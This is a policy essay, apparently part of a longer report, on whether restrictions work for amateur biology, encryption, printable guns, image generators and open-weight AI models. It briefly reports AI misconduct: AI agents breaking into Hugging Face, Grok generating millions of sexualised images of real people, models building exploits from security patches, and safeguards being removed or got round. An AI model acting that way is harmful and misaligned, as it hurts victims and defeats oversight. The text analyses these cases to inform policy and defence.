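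Comparing people who are subject to the norms with similar people who are not would give better evidence of whether the norms work. Community laboratories could publish how many proposals their safety committees had changed or refused, and what the proposals involved. If the committees rarely have to refuse anything dangerous, either few members want to try it or the rules deter them from asking. Closures could help distinguish these explanations. Montreal's community laboratory closed its premises in 2022, and British groups lost members after the pandemic began. If former members who carry on at home become less careful than those who find another group, the norms had probably helped keep them careful.

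Reports of near misses, which are usually more common than serious accidents, would help show how much avoiding such accidents has depended on luck. Some private laboratories also go unnoticed. In late 2022 a city inspector in Reedley, California, came across an unlicensed laboratory in a warehouse, with hundreds of mice and containers labelled with the names of dangerous pathogens. It belonged to a company that sold medical tests and had no connection to the amateur movement, so the movement's norms did not apply to it.

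On the available evidence, difficulty and lack of interest are probably the main reasons amateur biology has caused no catastrophes. Most amateurs in the 2013 survey were learning basic techniques on harmless organisms. Norms more plausibly explain why everyday practice has been fairly safe, because training and shared supervision directly address the carelessness that causes ordinary accidents.

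### Whether AI lowers the skill needed

If the difficulty of biology has prevented much of its misuse, anything that makes biology easier could increase the risk even if the norms stay the same. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models make it easier in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted tasks modelled on building a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models with some safety filters switched off.

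| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The trial therefore gives good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models but does not rule out a modest one. Nine beginners completed the sequence, five of them without AI, so inexperience was a serious but not absolute obstacle.

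A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), changes the explanation for the weak result. It examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the harder tasks. The original analysis had credited 56 participants with choosing suitable materials, but only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, partly because the models often gave wrong advice. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. The researchers also tested 2026 models, which no longer made several of these mistakes.

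Those 29 may also have been the most capable participants, so 41% could be too high for the rest. Still, the analysis weakens the case that lack of manual skill is a lasting safeguard. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that also took part in the reanalysis, argue that security specialists risk relying too much on this safeguard. Nobody has yet published a comparable laboratory trial with the newer models, so the size of the change is unknown.

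Automation could also remove some of the manual work. Scientists in Shanghai have built AutoDNA, a laboratory where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still had to set up the system, prepare its chemicals and fix some of its failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells, and did not test whether a novice could use the system for dangerous work.

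Participants in the 2025 trial also had a fully equipped laboratory and materials. Outside a trial, a beginner with good advice would still have to obtain the equipment and materials, and a supplier can refuse an order no matter how skilled the customer has become.

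## Restricting files: encryption, gun designs and image generators

A DNA company can restrict access by refusing orders, because its customers need a physical product that few people can make. A file is harder to restrict, because someone who wants it only needs to find one person who will share it. Governments and companies have still tried to restrict several kinds of file, including encryption software, designs for printable guns, and AI models that make sexual images of children or of real adults without their consent.

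### How files differ from goods

Copying a file costs almost nothing, every copy is as good as the original, and nobody can recall copies that have reached private computers. If everyone who has a file passes it to one new person a day, one copy becomes more than a million in twenty days.

Deleting most copies of a file therefore achieves much less than destroying most of a stock of physical goods. If customs officers destroy 99% of a stock of smuggled refrigerant, the rest can fill only a few air conditioners, whereas one copy of a file left after websites delete the other 99 can still supply everyone who finds it.

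Information can be controlled to some extent. Vermeer gives classified documents and intellectual property law as examples of important controls, though he considers such tools often necessary but not sufficient. Files can also lose their value over time, as software stops working on newer computers or better versions replace it.

A government or company can still act at several points:

1. **Publication.** A law can forbid the release of a file or require a licence first.
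2. **Hosting.** Websites can refuse to store the file or can delete it.
3. **Search.** Search engines and app shops can make it harder to find.
4. **Payment.** Card companies can stop serving the people who sell it or host it.
5. **Possession.** A law can punish people for having it.
6. **The machine.** A device or online service can refuse to use it for certain purposes.
7. **The act.** A law can punish what people do with it, whatever tool they used.

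Controls on publication matter most before the first release. The others can still have some effect years later.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, almost no one but governments used it. Academic researchers then invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. This alarmed the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

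The NSA first tried to control cryptography research. It failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding it, and it warned an engineering society that a planned symposium would break arms export rules. It also imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). After a public outcry and hearings in Congress, the agency began talking openly with academics in 1979, and they agreed on a limited security review of research. Vermeer credits this agreement for the controls' early success, but it later broke down as businesses came to need encryption too.

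For the next two decades, the government classed encryption products as munitions. Companies could not export strong encryption unless the product reserved a spare key for authorised access, an arrangement known as key escrow. In practice, many companies exported versions with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so small differences in length matter enormously. The times below assume a computer that tries a billion keys a second:

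| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^22 years |

Computers in the early 1990s were much slower, but by 1997 a student could break a 40-bit key in a few hours using a network of university workstations.

### The release of PGP and the court cases

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Reason's *When Encryption Was a Crime* recounts that the Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years on the theory that he had exported a munition by making PGP available. Prosecutors closed the case in 1996 without charging him.

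Simple Programmer's *History of the Internet* notes that the government still expected anyone publishing encryption software online to register as an arms dealer and apply for a licence. But the rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Volunteers abroad later scanned a printed version of the program and turned it back into working software.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that the export rules restricting it were unconstitutional, and an appeals court agreed in 1999. The appeals court then decided to rehear the case with a larger panel, but the government loosened the rules before it could, so the case never produced the final ruling that many later accounts assume. Other courts dismissed similar challenges. The Congressional Research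 Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains that the outcome usually depended on whether a court saw the code as mainly expressive or functional.

In September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that it would allow exports of encryption products with keys of any length, with some exceptions, and would not require key recovery (Congressional Research Service, *Encryption Technology*). The new rules came out in January 2000. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) reports that the computer industry saw them as a victory after a long struggle with the government.

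### Whether the export controls failed

As Vermeer found, determined users still got strong encryption. PGP was free, and programmers in other countries could write their own software. The controls affected people who used whatever came with their computer much more. Netscape, the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, had a version with 128-bit encryption for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. Getting the stronger version took extra steps, so many Americans used the weaker one too.

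The rules worked on Netscape because it was a company with an address, customers and a lot to lose. They probably kept default encryption weaker for several years, though they were not the only cause of the delay. Encryption also slowed down the computers of the time, and a patent on the main public-key method limited its use in the United States until 2000.

Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how valuable those years were, but the harms are easier to see. American software companies lost customers to foreign competitors, and weak encryption at home left Americans less secure. In 2015, fifteen years after the rules had changed, researchers found that attackers could trick more than a third of encrypted websites into using the old export-grade keys.

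### Designs for printable guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted the design for a 3D-printable plastic pistol called the Liberator online. Within days, the US State Department ordered the company to take the files down, using the same arms export rules it had once applied to encryption. By then people had downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies were circulating on file-sharing sites.

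Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the files were speech. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish them, but several states blocked the settlement in court. The company then began selling the files to Americans on mailed memory sticks, since the dispute was about publishing them online, where foreigners could download them. The Commerce Department later took over regulation of the files, and its rules still require a licence to post certain ready-to-print gun files on the open internet.

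The litigation kept one company's website restricted for years, but the designs stayed in circulation. According to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety (2026), the Liberator's design is now widely available online, and later printed guns are much better than it. Enthusiasts share new designs through online communities.

States have moved towards penalising distribution. California law allows civil lawsuits against anyone who knowingly distributes gun-making code to people in the state, except licensed manufacturers and a few official users. In early 2026 the state sued companies and individuals it accused of sharing such code, according to California Insider's *California Sues Companies for Supporting Ghost Gun Manufacturing*. News From The States counted six states that passed laws in 2026 on printed guns or guns without serial numbers, and some of those laws limit the distribution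 of design files. These laws are much less useful against anonymous accounts abroad than against named companies or known designers.

### Gun kits compared with gun files

A "ghost gun" is a privately made or assembled gun without a serial number. Until recently, most came from kits of nearly finished parts, which buyers could order without a background check. Kits and 3D printing produce similar guns, but a company has to make and ship a physical kit.

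Polymer80 was the leading seller of kits. Police in 17 cities that gave five years of data to Everytown, a gun control group, recovered no Polymer80 guns in connection with crimes in 2017 and 757 in 2021. In 2022 the federal firearms agency, ATF, began requiring serial numbers and background checks for many kits. Lawsuits and state bans also put pressure on Polymer80, which went out of business in 2024, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Gun safety advocates warn of a surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons*.

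California publishes a long series of figures on guns that police have linked to crimes, suspected of use in crimes or found in illegal possession. The shares below come from the counts in the California Department of Justice's *Crime Guns, Inspections, and Handguns in California* (2026):

| Year | With serial numbers | Without serial numbers | Share without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 37,089 | 858 | 2% |
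| 2019 | 42,822 | 3,369 | 7% |
| 2021 | 47,221 | 13,251 | 22% |
| 2023 | 46,978 | 10,603 | 18% |
| 2025 | 46,288 | 8,877 | 16% |

The number of guns without serial numbers fell by a third between 2021 and 2025, while the number with them fell by only 2%. A general decline in gun crime would probably have reduced both by similar proportions, so the restrictions on kits are a plausible cause. However, the figures for guns without serial numbers include old guns and guns whose numbers had been removed. They also don't separate kits from printed guns, and the 2025 figure is still more than twice the 2019 figure.

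Recoveries of printed guns, by contrast, have risen. In 20 cities with complete data, police recovered 32 in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025). In New York City alone, recoveries rose from 33 in 2023 to 123 in 2024. A lawyer at the Giffords Law Center, another gun control group, said that numbers were growing fastest where gun laws were strictest, which suggests that some people print guns because they can't easily buy them. Police have probably also become better at recognising printed guns.

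Printed guns are still a small share of all recovered guns, and the increase across these 20 cities was about 300 a year. California's yearly count of guns without serial numbers fell by more than 4,000 over a similar period. The two figures cover different places, so they can't show how many kit buyers switched to printing, but they don't suggest that printing has made up for most of the drop in kit guns.

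In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the federal rule on gun kits by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, deciding that the Gun Control Act covers at least some kits (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok*, 2025). But the rules on kits are not secure. Howe notes in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”* that the justices left room for challenges over particular products.

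In August 2026 a Texas judge blocked ATF from enforcing parts of the rule against Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide* (2026). Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge* reports that the judge found a tradition of home gunsmithing going back to colonial times. The Supreme Court's earlier ruling interpreted a statute, so it did not settle this constitutional question.

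### Printers that refuse to print guns

Since copies of the files can't be controlled, New York and California have turned to the 3D printers. Lieb (2026), in *‘It’s not going to work’*, reports that more than three million 3D printers exist worldwide and that some cost only a few hundred dollars. Under New York's law, signed in May 2026, experts will develop standards for software that compares each design with a library of gun parts and blocks close matches. Printers would need the software from 2029, or later if the experts decide it is not yet feasible.

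Supporters of the software point out that companies already use geometric search to find similar parts in large collections of designs. Gun parts are harder to identify this way because many have ordinary shapes. A pipe can look like a barrel, and an S-shaped wall hook can look like a part that makes a pistol fire automatically.

Even an accurate detector would block many harmless designs, because gun parts are such a small share of what people print. Suppose, for illustration, that printers in a state make 10 million objects a year, of which 1,000 are gun parts. The software catches 95% of the gun parts and wrongly refuses 0.1% of everything else:

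| | Printed objects | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gun parts | 1,000 | 950 |
| Everything else | 9,999,000 | About 10,000 |

The software would refuse about ten harmless objects for every gun part. Makers could reduce these errors by requiring a closer match, but then a designer could evade the software with smaller changes.

The head of the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both states' efforts, told Lieb that the technology is "not going to work" because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. Schneier, in *3D Printer Surveillance*, compares it with the locks that film and music companies put on digital files. Both try to stop a general-purpose machine from doing one thing, and he thinks both are bound to fail. These objections are strong when applied to people with technical skills. Everytown's best argument concerns teenagers and others who download a popular design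 and print it unchanged. Police in San Jose, for instance, found 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in an 18-year-old's bedroom.

California's bill became much weaker before it passed. The June 2026 version would have required the software from December 2029 and made it a crime to disable it in order to make guns. That version exempted printers sold only to certain industries and private resales of older machines. The final version has no fixed date, according to Everytown's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026). The state must wait until ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes a standard for the technology, and then has two years to adopt its own. The final bill's title mentions only changes to the Civil Code (LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026)), which suggests lawmakers dropped the new crime.

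Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026). Stevenson predicts in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (2026) that the law will have no effect because reliable detection is impossible and ASTM will therefore never issue a standard. This is probably too confident, since a standards body could settle for software that catches common designs. Manufacturers might then add that software to all their printers to avoid making separate models for two large states.

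A printed gun also needs parts and materials that are hard to print. California already requires sellers of separate gun barrels and gun-making machines to check buyers' ages. Controls on physical parts work no matter which file the maker used, much as DNA screening works no matter what instructions the customer has.

### Image generators as a precedent

Image generators are the closest precedent for open-weight AI models in general, because some are open-weight models themselves. An image generator turns a written description or an existing picture into a new picture. In August 2022, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, which runs on an ordinary gaming computer. The model came with a filter for sexual images, which users could remove.

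People soon fine-tuned the model to produce pornography, including images of real people and children. Fine-tuning often produces a small add-on file that others can download and use with the original model. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute reported finding almost 35,000 downloadable add-ons and models for imitating identifiable people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the people imitated were women.

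Stability AI tried to make the next version safer by removing most sexual images from its training data, but many users kept the old version. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 confirmed images of child abuse in a public dataset that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. It recommended that sites stop distributing the older models where feasible. In August 2024 the company Runway removed its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. Other users' copies remained there, so the removal made little practical difference.

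### Hosting and payment pressure on Civitai

Most of the add-ons in the Oxford study were on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. Civitai banned sexual images of real people, but for a long time it allowed models that imitated real people, which users could easily combine with models for pornography.

In spring 2025 Civitai tightened its rules on extreme content under pressure from payment companies. Its card processor still withdrew in May, because it did not want to serve a site with AI-generated adult material. In the same week, Civitai banned all models that imitate real people. It cited new laws as well, so payment pressure was probably only part of the reason. The site kept operating and offered other ways to pay, including cryptocurrency.

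The ban removed the models from the place where most people looked for them. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number in the Oxford study, although the two counts are not strictly comparable. Nobody has measured how often people downloaded the models that were moved, or how many images people made with copies they already had.

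Pressure from payment companies works on a model-sharing site because hosting large files and running image generators are expensive. It hardly affects volunteers who share files directly with one another. A card company can also cut off lawful adult content along with abuse, and it doesn't have to give anyone a hearing.

### Laws on abusive images and the tools that make them

Britain has gone further than most countries by targeting the models. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to possess, create or distribute an AI tool made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. The offence covers an add-on trained on abuse images, but it doesn't cover a general image generator merely because somebody could misuse it.

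This definition avoids burdening millions of lawful users and lets police act before they find any images. It also leaves a gap, because a person can combine a general model with a lawful add-on. The law on images also created a problem for developers, who might commit a crime by testing whether a model could produce abuse images. In November 2025 the government proposed letting approved organisations run such tests.

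The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not ban image-generation models or the private creation of fakes of adults. It also does not require platforms to publish how many removal requests they receive, so its effects will be hard to measure.

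The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Part of the increase reflects rapid improvement in video generators, and the charity can only count what its analysts find. The restrictions did not prevent rapid growth, although the figures don't show what would have happened without them.

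### "Nudify" apps

A "nudify" app turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Its users don't have to install a model or understand how one works. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By mid-2025, ten of the sites had closed or become unavailable in California.

Other nudify sites stayed open. In July 2025 the publication *Indicator* examined 85 of these sites and found that together they had averaged 18.5 million visitors a month over the previous six months. Many relied on large technology companies to host them or sign users in. These companies could therefore cut off much of the trade, though operators can change their names and suppliers. Meta sued one developer in June 2025 after the developer repeatedly got round the checks on Facebook and Instagram ads.

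Google said in 2024 that changes to its search rankings had reduced exposure to explicit images by more than 70% in searches for fakes of named people. The changes help protect victims from casual searches, but the figure doesn't measure how many fakes people made.

Events on the social network X in January 2026 showed how much convenience matters. Users asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and the results appeared publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Software for making similar images at home had existed for more than three years. After governments threatened action, the company restricted the feature for all users, which it could do because they could reach the model only through its servers.

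### Ordinary and determined users

The three cases allow a rough judgement of how each control affects people who use whatever is easy to find and people who will spend weeks looking for a way round it:

| Control | Ordinary users | Determined users |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before publication | Strong when they rely on a company's product, as with Netscape | Weak once anyone has released the file |
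| Removal by major hosts | Moderate, because fewer people come across the file | Weak, because they find or keep copies |
| Search ranking | Moderate | Weak |
| Payment | Moderate for commercial services | Weak for free files |
| Ban on possession | Probably moderate, through fear of punishment | Depends on whether police find them |
| Control in the machine | Strong on hosted services, untested on printers | Weak on machines they own |
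| Punishment of the act | Moderate | Depends on whether police find them |

The value of these controls depends on who causes the harm. Export controls on encryption did little to hinder the capable adversaries who worried the NSA. Nudify apps are a better target for restrictions because many of their users are teenagers who would not set up a model themselves, and each fake prevented spares a victim.

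Police have caught some determined users by ordinary detective work. Hugh Nelson, a British man who made abuse images to order with AI software, received an 18-year sentence in 2024 after an undercover officer contacted him in a chat room. In February 2025 a Europol-coordinated operation led to 25 arrests over a site that distributed AI-generated abuse images to customers who had made small online payments for a password. Both cases depended on the offender dealing with other people, and someone who downloads a model and uses it alone leaves much less for investigators to find.

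## Where open-weight AI models can be restricted

Stable Diffusion could run on a gaming computer from the day of its release, so the decision to publish it was the last good opportunity to control it. The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 are much larger, general-purpose language models. Few companies can train them, and most users need a powerful server to run them, either their own or a company's. Governments can therefore intervene at more points than they could with image generators or gun designs.

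### From training to use

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The table gives rough costs and counts for a model of about this size, from training to use.

| Step | Entry cost | Actors | Who could restrict it | How a restriction can come undone |
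|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Millions to hundreds of millions of dollars, or more | One or two dozen developers | Governments, chip makers, cloud companies | Cheaper methods, smuggled chips |
| Release | Almost nothing | The same developers, and anyone who steals or leaks the file | The developer's government | One release anywhere is enough, and nobody can recall it |
| Hosting the file | Low | A few large sites, many small ones | The sites and their governments | Users upload copies elsewhere |
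| Fine-tuning | Low | Many thousands | Cloud companies, if the user rents chips | Users do it on their own machines |
| Running | About a cent per request, or several hundred thousand dollars for servers | Many hosting companies, and anyone with enough hardware | Hosting and cloud companies | Users change provider or buy servers |
| Building it into a product | Low | Millions of firms and individuals | Regulators, employers, government buyers | Sellers rename the model or hide its origin |

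Developers rarely publish their training costs. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that the chip time for the final training run of its V3 model, released in 2024, cost about $5.6 million. That figure excluded salaries, failed experiments and the cost of buying the chips. The largest models of 2026 probably cost many times more.

The Washington Times (2026) names seven major Chinese AI developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. All of them have released some weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) adds releases by Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and France's Mistral. Only a few developers are near the top at any one time, and that group changes quickly. In April 2026 the three leading open-weight models came from Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, according to *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By December the best American open-weight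 model came from Amazon.

Running a model this large takes a lot of memory. In a common compressed format, each parameter takes half a byte, so Kimi K3's weights fill about 1.4 terabytes, nearly ninety times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Two servers with eight AI chips each can hold them. Such servers cost several hundred thousand dollars to buy. Renting both would cost about $48 an hour at $3 per chip.

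Most users don't need to rent or buy servers, because they can pay a hosting company for each request. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro and $10 per million it produces. A request with 2,000 tokens in and 1,000 out therefore costs 1.4 cents. Hosting companies can keep records and refuse customers, but a user who rents or buys servers can avoid these companies.

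A model is hard to trace once it is in use. Firms can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes. The committee investigated Chinese models with another congressional committee, and the two questioned companies including Airbnb and DoorDash about their use of AI. They found that many American firms had adopted Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and good enough.

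### How far open weights trail closed models

If closed models reach a dangerous ability first, the delay before open-weight models catch up is a warning period. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay by finding the first day that a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December no open-weight model had scored higher, so the delay had grown to 93 days.

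Other groups use different tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch's Barry applied a similar method to cybersecurity alone. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own cybersecurity tests, including simulated networks that a model must break into.

| Test | Lag of the best open-weight model |
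|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days, or 177 for the best American model |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months |

The measured lag depends on the choice of test as well as the date. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on those with public questions but 8–10 months on those with private ones. Developers may have trained their models, deliberately or not, on material close to the public questions. All these figures leave out unreleased closed models, so the lag behind the leading laboratories is longer than measured.

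An ability reaches home computers later still. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match or beat the best models of a year earlier. Cybersecurity gives a recent example of the first part of this sequence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. In August the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) released the weights of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model has a similar ability. If Epoch AI's one-year trend applied to this ability, home computers could run a model that has it in about spring 2027. But the trend comes from general benchmarks, and small models may do worse on long, complicated attacks.

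### The case for control before release

These facts support an argument that training and release form a chokepoint:

1. Few organisations can train leading models.
2. Each of those organisations answers to some government.
3. The lag between closed and open-weight models leaves time to prepare.
4. Nobody can reverse a release, so control has to come before it.

Premise 4 is the most secure. A company can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but when Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion, everyone else's copies remained. A government that wrongly delays a release can permit it later, but it can't undo a release it wrongly permitted. Delay also withholds open weights from researchers and defenders, whom they help. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the site used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in its defence, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier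 on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Falling costs

Premise 1 is true of leading models but becomes false over time for any fixed ability. Vinicius Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites estimates that AI hardware costs fall by about 30% a year. Researchers estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Together these trends cut the cost of reaching a fixed level roughly fourfold each year. Suppose that the first developer to reach some ability spends $100 million:

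| Years later | Cost of reaching the same ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million |
| 1 | $25 million |
| 2 | $6.3 million |
| 3 | $1.6 million |
| 4 | $0.4 million |

The trends may not continue, and a newcomer would also need data and skilled staff. But a rule that binds only the ten richest developers would control such an ability for perhaps two or three years. That is enough if only the newest models are dangerous, because the leading developers will build them. If an ability remains dangerous after it becomes cheap to develop, as help with making a pathogen might, controlling training only postpones the problem.

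### Developers in several countries

The developers described in premise 2 have offices, staff and bank accounts, so governments can find them much more easily than anonymous gun designers. But these developers answer to different governments. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because somebody might have found a way around their cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities quickly, so it withdrew the models for everyone. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model.

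The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets almost anyone use it. Z.ai must have started building the model before the order, but the timing shows how quickly users could find a weaker alternative. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

A dangerous ability becomes widely available if even one developer releases a model that has it. Suppose 12 developers could release such a model, and each independently has a 95% chance of holding back. The chance that all 12 hold back is 0.95^12, or 54%. If each has an 80% chance, it is 7%. Real developers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but the calculation shows why a national rule achieves much less than an agreement covering every country with a capable developer.

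An agreement to restrict open-weight models would need at least the United States and China, and both governments have reasons to favour release. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". In September 2026 the US Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that the United States also debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

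China has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and its government has enough control over its companies to do so. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes US limits on government purchases and support for domestic competitors. Neither measure prevents a private user from downloading a Chinese model.

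### Theft, imitation and smuggled chips

Model weights can be leaked or stolen even if the developer doesn't release them publicly. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. A thief with access to a company's systems could copy a 1.4-terabyte file in about three hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the company limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take 13 days, giving security staff more time to notice the theft. Rules on release therefore work only if developers also protect their unreleased weights.

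A competitor can also learn from a model without stealing it, by training its own model on the first model's answers. This is called distillation. The House committees say that major Chinese developers used false accounts to collect answers from American models on a large scale. Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced new defences in October 2026, including limits on users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation. These defences may slow imitation, but a company that sells its model's answers to millions of people can't keep all those answers from competitors.

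Chip controls are meant to give the United States influence over developers abroad, since American companies design most of the best AI chips. In April 2026 a House committee accused China of using "sophisticated smuggling networks" to get around the controls (Pearson 2026, *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says*). Gomes cites a network that handled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, more than twice the 2,048 that DeepSeek said it used to train V3.

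But V3 was cheap to train, and developers now use far larger clusters. Smuggling therefore does more to keep a developer within a few months of the leaders than to help it overtake them. Just Security similarly argues that export controls in general may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

### What the lag is worth

Premise 3 depends on how people use the months before open-weight models catch up. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This helped because attackers can't use a flaw once its owner has fixed it.

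Published security fixes can also help attackers by revealing flaws before users receive the updates. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the original flaws and built successful attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Even if defenders have months to find flaws, they can lose much of the benefit when updates take weeks to reach users.

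Forecasts of the lag can also be wrong. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The House committees concluded that nobody could still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. Barry's figure of six to seven months is an average over many tests, while the committees relied on one ability, building complete attacks, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

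AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the lag between closed and open-weight models has roughly held. The two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, although Claude Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights date from November. A steady five-month lag is useful for fixing software, but much less useful against dangers that take years to prepare for, such as a new pathogen that requires a vaccine and factories to produce the vaccine.

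Lambert (2026), who works on open models, reconsidered his view of their cyber risks in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026. He thought the risks had begun to materialise. He also saw the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people were repairing software.

### Existing rules on weights

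Several laws already apply to the developers of large models, and they use the amount of computation in training to decide which models to cover. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters that the model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

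The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, three times as many. The main American state laws start at 10^26:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
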